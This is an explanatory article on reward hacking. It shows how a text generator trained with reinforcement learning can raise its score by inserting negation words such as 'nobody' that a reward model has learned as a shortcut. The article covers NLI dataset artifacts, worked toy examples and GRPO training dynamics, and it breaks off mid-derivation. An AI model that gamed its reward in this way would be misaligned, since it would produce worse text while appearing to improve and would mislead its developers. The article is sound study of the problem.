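# How text generators exploit reward models that have learned surface cues such as negation words

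## What does it mean for a reward model to learn a shortcut?

A reward model is a program that gives a piece of text a numerical score for how good it is. Developers use reward models to train text generators, including the language models behind chatbots. The generator writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method suits qualities like helpfulness, which are hard to define with a formula, because people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and a model can learn to predict their choices.

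The generator learns whatever raises the reward model's score. A reward model may learn to give extra credit for a surface feature, such as the word "not" or "nobody", because texts with that word happened to have good labels in its training data. The generator can then raise its score by adding the word, without improving the text. Negation words make a good test case, partly because they are common. *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier counts that put some form of negation in about a quarter of English sentences. A reader can also usually check at a glance whether a "not" denies what it should, which is harder with a vaguer feature such as a confident tone.

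### The generator, the scorer and the training objective

Researchers call the generator a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The policy is a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y given a prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The reference policy, π_ref, is the generator before reward training.

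The simplest reward model is a classifier. People label each text 1 if it has the wanted property and 0 if it lacks it, and the model learns to output a probability p that the label is 1. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[label × log p + (1 − label) × log(1 − p)]

For a text with label 1, the loss is 0.11 if the model outputs p = 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs p = 0.1. After training, p can serve as the reward. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained small generators this way in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*.

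Chatbot developers more often start from preference data: pairs of answers to one prompt, in which a person has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The model gives every item i a hidden positive strength s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at s_i / (s_i + s_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, s_i = exp(r_i), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_i) gives

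P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score r(x, y). Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

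The loss is 0.69 when the chosen and rejected answers get equal scores. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. It also contains no information about why the person preferred one answer. If the chosen answers contain "not" more often than the rejected ones, the reward model can lower the loss by giving extra points for "not", just as it could by giving extra points for good sense.

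Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over training prompts and over the outputs that the policy writes for them. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy: it is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). Take a reference policy that writes one of two sentences with equal probability. If training turns it into a policy that always writes the first, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69, and with β = 0.1 the move costs about 0.07 units of reward. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase the score.

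Lambert recounts that around the release of ChatGPT, the standard recipe had three stages, each run once. Developers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples to teach it the question-and-answer format. They then built a reward model from about 100,000 prompts with paired answers, and used reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 more prompts. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and for tasks such as mathematics they often replace the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer. Learned reward models are still used where no such check exists.

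### Proxy reward, shortcuts and reward hacking

The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that people wanted the score to measure. It does not appear in the objective, but human judges can estimate it on a sample of outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward. This subtraction needs care with Bradley-Terry scores because their zero point is arbitrary. The paper also gives a criterion that is easier to apply, which is that a proxy is misspecified if it does not preserve the true reward's ranking of outputs.

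A reward model can rank responses wrongly because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, because grass had been a good predictor of "cow". The researchers also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would have worked on the original pictures too, since the moons were smaller. Location, pixel count and shape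 all give the same answers on pictures with the original layout and sizes, so no test on such pictures could have shown which rule the network had learned.

This limit of testing matters more for a reward model than for most classifiers. A classifier of farm photographs may keep receiving pictures of cows on grass for years, but a reward model scores the outputs of a policy being trained to increase those scores, so it may soon have to score texts unlike those it was trained on.

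Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Pang and colleagues prefer the term "reward gaming", because "hacking" can also mean reward tampering, in which a system alters the reward mechanism itself, for instance by running code that changes it. Wang and colleagues list "reward overoptimization" and "specification gaming" as synonyms or closely related terms. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "reward misgeneralization" for the usual cause, a reward model's reliance on spurious features.

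Definitions of hacking also differ in whether they require the true reward to fall. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts with a proxy that correlates positively with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and counts the outcome as hacking only if the true reward ends up below that policy's level. A policy that added "not" throughout its answers and got no worse would not meet this definition, though it would meet the broader one. The positive correlation is still a good description of a shortcut before training starts, when the cue and the quality mostly occur together in the base policy's outputs and the scores look sound.

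### The guitar example

In a constructed example, a generator receives the sentence "A woman is playing a guitar on a stage" and must write a sentence that contradicts it. The reward is the probability of "contradiction" from a natural language inference (NLI) classifier. NLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, define the labels by truth values. If the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must be true, a contradictory one must be false, and a neutral one could be either.

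Contradiction also depends on a convention about what the sentences refer to. "The woman is asleep" contradicts the premise only if it describes the same woman at the same moment. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) tied both sentences to one scene. To build their corpus of 570,000 pairs, called SNLI, crowd workers read a photograph's caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Without such a rule, the labels are indeterminate. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking.

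Under the same-scene convention, four possible outputs sort as follows.

| Output | Negation word | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is on the stage | yes | contradiction |
| The woman is asleep | no | contradiction |
| Nobody is singing | yes | neutral |
| Somebody is singing | no | neutral |

The last two are neutral because the woman may be singing along or playing an instrumental piece. A classifier that gives "Nobody is singing" a higher probability of contradiction than "The woman is asleep" has ranked them in the wrong order, probably because of the word "nobody". This word is a negation cue, which a model treats as evidence for a label regardless of what the sentence means. This explanation is plausible because Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that crowd workers often produced contradictions by adding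 a negation.

That comparison is not conclusive, though. Gururangan and colleagues also list "sleeping" among the words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI, because a sleeping person contradicts almost any activity. A classifier might therefore score "The woman is asleep" highly without comparing it with the premise, and this shortcut would mask the effect of the negation shortcut. The last two rows of the table are a better test because they form a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the feature under test. Both are neutral, so a sound classifier should give both a low probability of contradiction, and a large gap between them can only come from replacing "somebody" with "nobody".

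In an invented example, the classifier gives 0.9 to "Nobody is singing" and 0.6 to "The woman is asleep", and the reference policy writes each of them half the time. Only the second is a real contradiction, so its true reward is 1 and the first sentence's is 0. The reference policy then has an average proxy reward of 0.75 and an average true reward of 0.5. A policy that always writes "Nobody is singing" has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0. With β = 0.1, its KL penalty is about 0.07, which is less than the 0.15 gain in proxy reward, so the worse policy still scores higher on the training objective. The same classifier would have looked accurate if the reference policy had mostly written sentences like "Nobody is on the stage".

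Researchers have used NLI scores in similar ways. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) trained a generator on SNLI with a classifier's entailment score as a reward. The reward also included a language model's likelihood score, to keep the text fluent, and a measure of word overlap with the premise, partly to rule out trivial outputs. Mersinias and Mahowald (2023), in *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?*, used an NLI model during generation to steer text towards entailment, neutrality or contradiction with the preceding text, and human annotations favoured neutrality overall. The system in *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) searches for answers that agree with retrieved documents, using a reward that severely penalises a high contradiction score. A classifier with the negation shortcut would steer that search away from correct answers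 that contain "not".

### Rewarding what negation accompanies, and rewarding negation itself

In the guitar example, people want contradiction, and negation is only one way to express it. So and colleagues describe others, including antonyms (a policy that "was a success" or "was a failure"), changed numbers, and swapped roles, as in "Alice hired Bob" and "Bob hired Alice". Negation words are also an unreliable sign of disagreement and caution. "That figure is wrong" expresses disagreement without a negation word, while "Not only is that right, it is brilliant" expresses agreement with one. For a user with chest pain, "Call an ambulance now" is a cautious reply with no negation words, while "You do not need a doctor and there is no risk" is reckless and contains two.

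The problem changes when the generator's task is to negate the guitar sentence and the reward model must judge whether it has done so. The expected answer is "A woman is not playing a guitar on a stage". But "A woman who is not wearing a hat is playing a guitar on a stage" also contains "not", and it does not negate the main claim. In their benchmark, So and colleagues call this local negation and include examples of it to catch models that only detect the cue.

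Linguists distinguish a negation cue from its scope, the part of the sentence it affects, and its focus, the part of the scope that the speaker intends as false. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) describes all three. In *ScoNe*, She, Bowman and colleagues (2023) illustrate scope with two sentences that each contain one "wasn't". In the first, a person who attended a talk "wasn't happy". In the second, "wasn't" applies to the attendance instead, so the person was happy but did not attend. Examples from Truong and colleagues include "They were friends in no time", which means that they did become friends, and "They saw not one but three dolphins", which means that they did see dolphins. The dolphin sentence is a corrective negation, which rejects one thing and asserts another.

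She and her colleagues also write a short program that expresses a flawed rule a model might learn. The rule counts the negation words and reverses the verdict if there is exactly one, wherever it appears. A reward model that followed this rule would give the full reward in the example of the woman without a hat.

The two cases need different training data. For contradiction, developers can collect examples in which "nobody" is equally common under every label, so the word alone does not predict the label. This is harder for negation, because nearly every correct output contains a negation word. The word will keep predicting the label unless the data also include many wrong outputs with a "not" in the wrong place.

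## Why do classifiers treat "not" and "nobody" as evidence?

Classifiers pick up the negation cue from the way people make training data. The SNLI crowd workers had to write roughly 190,000 contradictions, and a quick way to write a false sentence is to deny something. For a photograph captioned "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Nothing is wrong with that pair or its label. The bias appears only in the collection as a whole, because workers used negation more often in contradictions than in sentences meant to be true or possibly true.

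Gururangan and colleagues measured how well such habits predict the label by training a classifier on the hypothesis alone. They used fastText, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. If the workers' sentences carried no trace of their labels, it could do no better than always guessing the most common label. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, against 34.3% for that guess. On MultiNLI, a later corpus whose premises come from many kinds of writing, it got 53.9% right on the genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, against about 35% for guessing. Two other classifiers trained without the premise did about as well.

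To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This measure is zero when the word and the label occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often. The researchers also added 100 to every raw count to keep words that appeared only a few times from ranking first by chance. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strongly associated with contradiction. So was "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, and "tall", "favorite" and "because" with neutral sentences.

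Some cue words come from the instructions given to workers. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines used "There are animals outdoors" as the example entailment, and both "animals" and "outdoors" became cues for entailment. But the example contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contains no negation. The workers seem to have started using negation on their own, so a better example might not have prevented it.

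A classifier that also sees the premise could ignore all these giveaways. To check whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into the examples that fastText got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the examples fastText got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that the models rely heavily on the giveaways. The gap suggests this, but examples that a word-counting classifier gets wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

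### A strong cue that barely affects test accuracy

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, counted the SNLI pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't" in either sentence. Of these pairs, 58.4% are contradictions, compared with a third of the whole corpus. But only 3.3% of contradictions and 1.1% of entailments contain any of the three.

The strength of the cue is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The shift that comes with a negation is

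log(0.584 / 0.416) − log(0.333 / 0.667) = 0.34 − (−0.69) = 1.03

so the odds of contradiction rise by a factor of about 2.8. Suppose that a classifier has learned this shift and simply adds it to whatever else it has found in the sentence. A hypothesis that would have scored 0.60 for contradiction then scores 0.81 once it contains "not". If that score is the reward, a single word has earned 0.21.

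Nobody would notice this on an ordinary test because the cue is rare. The two percentages imply that about 1.9% of SNLI pairs contain a negation (0.033 × 0.333 / 0.584). A test set of 10,000 pairs would have about 188, of which 110 are contradictions and 78 are something else. A classifier that is 85% accurate throughout would get about 160 of the 188 right. If it labeled all 188 as contradictions instead, it would get 110 right, and its overall accuracy would fall from 85.0% to 84.5%. Sampling error on a test of that size is about 0.36 points. But if a policy learns to put "not" in every output, every case the reward model judges will contain a negation, rather than about 2% of them.

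In MultiNLI the cue is both stronger and more common. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) gives the training examples by label and by whether the hypothesis has a negation word:

| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

In MultiNLI, 76.1% of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions. The log-odds shift is 1.85, which multiplies the odds of contradiction by more than six. Such hypotheses appear in 7% of all examples. The comparison with SNLI is rough because the word lists differ. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, defined the MultiNLI groups by looking for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and left out plain "not".

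The smallest of the six groups, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples, or 0.7%. These cases could teach a classifier that an example containing "nobody" or "no" can still be an entailment. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, on the data in the standard way, it reached 82.5% accuracy on the test set but only 65.7% on its worst group. It had classified at least 99.9% of that group's training examples correctly, so a developer who looked only at the training examples would have concluded that the model had learned to handle the exceptions, when it had largely memorised them. Sagawa and colleagues proposed training on the worst group's loss as a remedy.

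The classifier is often confident when it makes these mistakes. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, let a BERT model trained on MultiNLI abstain on the half of the examples it was least confident about. Accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, but accuracy on the worst group rose only from 65% to 75%, because many of the errors there were confident ones. If the classifier's probability is used as a reward, a confident error in favour of the rewarded label gives a high score to text that doesn't deserve it.

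### What happens when someone adds a negation

Correlations in the data make the shortcut likely, but they do not prove that a given classifier has learned it. Researchers have to test for it by changing the text and checking whether the prediction changes.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested InferSent, a sentence classifier trained on SNLI, on comparisons. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails "The man is not more cheerful than the woman" and contradicts "The woman is not more cheerful than the man". The two hypotheses contain the same words in a different order. InferSent tended to label both as contradictions, and got 45.2% of such pairs right, compared with 84.8% on SNLI's own test set. The "not" had to outweigh the heavy word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which in SNLI is evidence against contradiction. Only 8.5% of the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most overlap are contradictions.

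They then trained the same architecture from scratch on SNLI mixed with about 40,000 comparison sentences of this and similar kinds. It classified more than 99% of new comparisons correctly, and its accuracy on SNLI did not fall. So the architecture could learn word order, but it didn't need to on the original data because the word "not" was enough.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis made one SNLI classifier label 99.43% of entailments as contradictions, but unrelated words such as "championship" also sharply reduced its accuracy. Adding "nobody" also garbles the sentence or changes its meaning, so a fairer test adds a negation that preserves the meaning.

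The best-known test of that kind is weaker evidence that models treat negation as a sign of contradiction than its main result implies. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. The added phrase is always true, so the correct labels stayed the same, but the accuracy of six models fell by about 23 percentage points on average. If the models had taken "not" as evidence of contradiction, they should have made more false predictions of "contradiction", but the extra errors were false predictions of "neutral". Naik and colleagues suggest that the added words mattered mainly because they made the hypothesis look less like the premise. Their control supports this explanation, since appending "and true is true", which has no negation, lowered the same models'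 accuracy by about 17 points, leaving at most six of the 23 points to be explained by "false" and "not" together.

Their better evidence for the cue comes from ordinary, unaltered sentences. Before building the test, they sorted a sample of 100 errors by the strongest model of its type on MultiNLI by apparent cause. In 13% of them, a strong negation word had apparently led the model to predict contradiction for a pair that was neutral or an entailment. In one pair, the premise was that enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of *The Lion King* was dwindling, and the hypothesis was that the show was "no longer enthusiastically attended". The model labelled the pair a contradiction. The sorting rests on the researchers' judgement of what caused each error.

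After training on the stress test itself, one model, a simple recurrent network, recovered nearly all its accuracy on hypotheses ending in "and false is not true". It had learned to disregard only that phrase, so its accuracy dropped back to 49% when the hypotheses ended in "and green is not red" instead.

Classifiers can also make the opposite error and act as if a negation were absent. She et al. tested DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, after training it on three standard NLI datasets. If the cowboy did not fall off a horse, he did not fall off a racehorse, whereas falling off a horse does not imply falling off a racehorse. A single "not" that covers the verb in both sentences therefore reverses the inference. DeBERTa got 5% of these examples right. It got between 82% and 91% right when the sentences had no negation, when the negation covered some other part of the sentence, or when two negations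 cancelled out, all cases in which ignoring every "not" still gives the right answer.

Classifiers trained on similar data overreact to "not" in one test and ignore it in another. In training, a "not" found only in the hypothesis may have been a useful sign of contradiction, while a "not" found in both sentences was not informative. Whatever the reason, the classifier responds to where the word appears and has not learned how it changes a sentence's meaning. Training on suitable examples again fixed the problem. With She and colleagues' own training examples and a related set added, DeBERTa scored 100% in every condition.

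### Data that teach a classifier to penalise negation

In the guitar example, the reward was the probability of contradiction, so adding "nobody" increased it. If the reward is the probability of entailment, the generator can get a higher reward from the same classifier by avoiding negation.

A penalty on negation matters most for factual consistency classifiers, which judge whether a text such as a summary agrees with its source. Developers can easily create examples of inconsistent sentences with a program that inserts "not" into true ones. If the program only inserts the word, "not" becomes a nearly perfect sign of error. Having the program also delete existing negations weakens this cue but doesn't remove it, because most true sentences are affirmative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 true sentences contain a negation, and the program flips all 1,000 to create false versions. The 900 affirmative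 sentences gain a "not" and the 100 negative ones lose theirs. The combined dataset then has 1,000 sentences with a negation, and 900 of them are false.

A generator rewarded for consistency under such a classifier could score higher by leaving out "The trial did not show a benefit", even when that is accurate, and writing about something the trial did show. This prediction follows from the arithmetic, but confirming it would require training a generator against such a classifier. The closest real data come from fact-checking. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) reports that most claims containing negation in FEVER, a dataset of claims labeled by whether evidence supports or refutes them, are in the "refutes" class. Supported claims with negation, such as "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage", are a small minority, and classifiers often get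 them wrong. Many of these misleading patterns came from people writing the claims, without a program inserting the negation words.

### Sometimes "not" is the right evidence

A classifier shouldn't be trained to ignore "not", because the word can change what a sentence means. If the classifier were scoring exclamation marks instead, training it to ignore them would be a simple fix in principle.

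*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes this distinction precise with two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with both the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if the feature were added. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, because replacing "Spielberg" with another name does not make a positive review negative, and adding "Spielberg" does not make a negative review positive.

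Negation is different because a "not" can be necessary for a contradiction without being sufficient. One of their examples has the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Removing the "not" removes the contradiction, but adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence will rarely make it contradict an arbitrary premise. The word isn't always necessary, either. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis has her angrily remarking "This will not work!", the contradiction comes from her anger and would remain without the "not".

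Reward hacking by negation exploits the difference between necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" should affect the reward model's score, but it shouldn't be enough to earn a high score by itself. When the model scores as if it were enough, a generator can earn the reward by inserting "not" into whatever it was going to write.

The distinction also limits how one can test for the problem. For the director's name, a tester can swap names and check that the score does not change. The same test on "not" would fail a perfect classifier, because its score should change when the meaning does. The tester has to keep the negation and change the words around it, which introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues show this with another cue, heavy word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which models treat as a sign of entailment. They tested RoBERTa-large on pairs that overlap heavily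 but are not entailments. It got 93.6% right when the pairs came from MultiNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, whose examples also require understanding constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. A tester who had only the HANS result would have blamed the overlap cue for errors that were due in large part to unfamiliar grammar. In the guitar example, a tester can swap "somebody" and "nobody" only because both versions happen to have the same correct label.

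Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers delete every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a false sign of those labels. Balancing the word across labels is better, and a 2025 study used counterfactual examples to rebalance reward-model data in this way. But Joshi and colleagues found that balancing does not make a classifier equally accurate on examples with and without a necessary feature, and that erasing the feature from the model's internal representation seriously harms its performance.

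Even the correct label can be disputed. *Not What You Meant* (2026) deals with reasoning from missing information, where "not" can have several legitimate meanings. A traveller may conclude that there is no noon train because the timetable lists none, but a doctor should be slower to conclude that a patient has no allergies because the medical record lists none. When the paper's prompts did not specify a meaning, two frontier models, claude-sonnet-5 and gpt-5.6-sol, defaulted to the same one. People who label data for a reward model also have to choose a meaning, even if their instructions don't specify one.

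### Negation in the language models of 2026

The classifiers in these experiments are mostly small and old by the standards of 2026. Developers now build reward models from large language models, which generally handle negation much better than InferSent but still make surprising errors.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid would answer correctly. They tested eight models and counted how often each repeated its original answer, using only questions it had first answered correctly. The rate ranged from 37% to 71%. It was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which was its developer's strongest model when the paper appeared.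 These rates probably overstate how often models misread negation in normal use, because the questions are odd and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typo.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the separate word "not". The paper also cites an audit in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt used a simple negation.

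Two groups have looked inside models to see what goes wrong with negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores of a right and a wrong next word. The right word scored higher in 92% to 97% of prompts without negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with it, where chance would give 50%. Adding the negation did move the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but the wrong word still scored higher in roughly half of the prompts.

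The researchers traced the computation in two of the models. Early layers carry the "not" to the word it negates, and middle layers build a representation of the combination, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". Later layers promote words that are merely associated with the negated concept, which leads a model to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". When the researchers disabled attention in those later layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%.

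Yoon and colleagues explain the failures differently. In the models they examined, negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and boosts a favourite alternative of the same type, such as Paris for capitals. The model fails when this correction is too weak or when the favourite alternative is itself the answer to avoid. The correction is too weak more often when the model was more confident in the original answer. In Gemma 3 12B, one component's attention to the words that identify the answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model handled the negation successfully, and from 38% to 17% when it failed. Doubling negation's effect on the activity of a selected set of neurons changed the answer in about 41% of the failures.

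The two accounts disagree about whether another process overrides the negation or the negation's effect is too weak from the start. Each group's intervention fixed only some of the errors, so both accounts may be partly right. Both agree that the models register the "not" but give it too little weight. A reward model built on such a language model could inherit that weakness and still learn from its preference data to reward the word itself, much as SNLI classifiers learned to treat it as evidence for a label. Neither group tested reward models, and whether such a reward explains chatbots' tendency to write "not X, but Y" is a separate question.

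Yoon and colleagues also tried to correct the weakness through training, and one of their attempts taught the model a new shortcut. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on example answers to negated questions, and the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on questions like those used in training. But the model had learned to fall back on a few stock answers. When a question ruled out the stock answer, the model changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before the training. A different method demanded a larger shift the more confident the model had been, without prescribing the new answer. It also reached 97%, and it raised the figure for cases where the stock answer was ruled out to 40%.

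## How does a policy find the shortcut and amplify it?

A policy finds the shortcut when it happens to write the cue, and training then makes it write the cue more often. This requires no information about how the reward model works, because almost any language model writes "not" and "nobody" now and then.

### One training step

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm for reward training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one step of it into four parts. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt. The reward model scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores to get each output's advantage. Finally, it adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

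Suppose that a policy writes 20 sentences meant to contradict the guitar sentence. One contains "nobody" and scores 0.95, and the other 19 each score 0.60. The average is 0.6175. Leaving out the division, the advantage is 0.3325 for the sentence with "nobody" and −0.0175 for each of the others, so that one sentence gets 19 times the weight of any other in the update. The update makes every word in that sentence more likely, including words that had nothing to do with the score. When later prompts are about dogs or bicycles, the other words will change, but "nobody" will appear in high-scoring outputs again, and the increases in its probability will add up.

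### Slow growth, then fast growth

The mathematics is simplest for a policy with a single decision to make, whether to use a negation word. Let z be the logit (the log-odds) of that choice, so that the probability of a negation is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Let Δ be the reward gap, the average score of outputs with a negation minus the average score of those without. The expected reward is then a constant plus pΔ. Training moves z in the direction that increases the expected reward, at a learning rate η. Since dp/dz = p(1 − p),

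dz/dt = η p(1 − p) Δ

Averaging over sampled outputs gives the same result. With probability p, an output contains a negation, its advantage is (1 − p)Δ, and the derivative of its log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p. With probability 1 − p, it contains no negation, its advantage is −pΔ, and the derivative is −p. The average of the advantage times the derivative is therefore p(1 − p)²Δ + (1 − p)p²Δ, which simplifies to p(1 − p)Δ.

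The probability itself changes at the rate dp/dt = η[p(1 − p)]²Δ. Rad and colleagues derive an equation of this form for the share of bad solutions, with a gap in normalised advantages in place of Δ. At p = 0.5 the rate is about 28 times what it is at p = 0.05. If o is the starting odds, p / (1 − p), the time needed to reach 50% is

(1/o − o − 2 log o) / (ηΔ)

In units of 1/(ηΔ), that comes to about 25 for a policy that starts with negation in 5% of its outputs, 108 for one that starts at 1%, and 1,013 for one that starts at 0.1%. The first policy takes nearly half of its 25 units to get from 5% to 10%. A policy that never writes the cue will never learn it, because the reward model never scores an output that contains it. Small groups also make the start less predictable. With negation in 5% of outputs, two-thirds of groups of eight contain no negation and so carry no information about it.

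A rare shortcut can therefore stay hidden while the policy learns something better. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, simulates a policy that can fail a task, solve it honestly or use a hack. The honest solution works on 80% of tasks and the hack always works. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the honest solution first and switches to the hack with further training. When the simulation draws random samples instead of following the exact average, some runs draw the hack early by chance and learn it much sooner. A developer who inspected the guitar policy halfway through training might see only that its contradictions had improved.

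The same feedback helps to explain why a policy may settle on one stock phrase when several would score equally well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for any two outcomes i and j with advantages a_i and a_j,

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The policy update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability. If "Nobody is singing" and "No one is singing" both score 0.95, the one the policy writes more often is reinforced more strongly, and its lead grows. A rarer outcome can still overtake the leader if it has a higher score, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that an early lead is irreversible. As the leader becomes more common, the average reward approaches its score, so its advantage shrinks toward zero while the rarer outcome's stays positive. This is why the hack overtakes the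 honest solution in Geodesic's simulation.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

So far the size of the reward gap has set the pace. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can remove that dependence. With only two possible scores, the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)) in a large group. Dividing by it turns the equation for z into

dz/dt = η √(p(1 − p))

and Δ has dropped out. A reward model that gave negation a bonus of 0.01 would push the policy as hard as one that gave it 0.35. In practice the scores also vary for other reasons, which increases the standard deviation and weakens the effect, but small biases still count for more than their size suggests. In the extreme case of groups of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores.

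*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect with a Bradley-Terry style reward model, whose scores are noisy and often close together. Training without the division gave better and more varied answers. The division made little difference where the reward was sparse and noise-free. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports the same problem in image generation, where reward models give similar pictures nearly equal scores. It calls the inflated differences "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to them.

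### Where training stops under a KL penalty

Without a penalty, z keeps rising and p approaches 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue more generally in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone reduces a language model to a degenerate distribution. The KL penalty changes where training converges.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. For a fixed prompt, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximise

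Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Adding a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that does not depend on y into a constant, gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Training reweights the reference policy by multiplying each output's probability by an exponential function of its reward. Physicists have long known this formula as the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory to language-model researchers, who largely rediscovered it on their own.

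For two outputs, the constant cancels:

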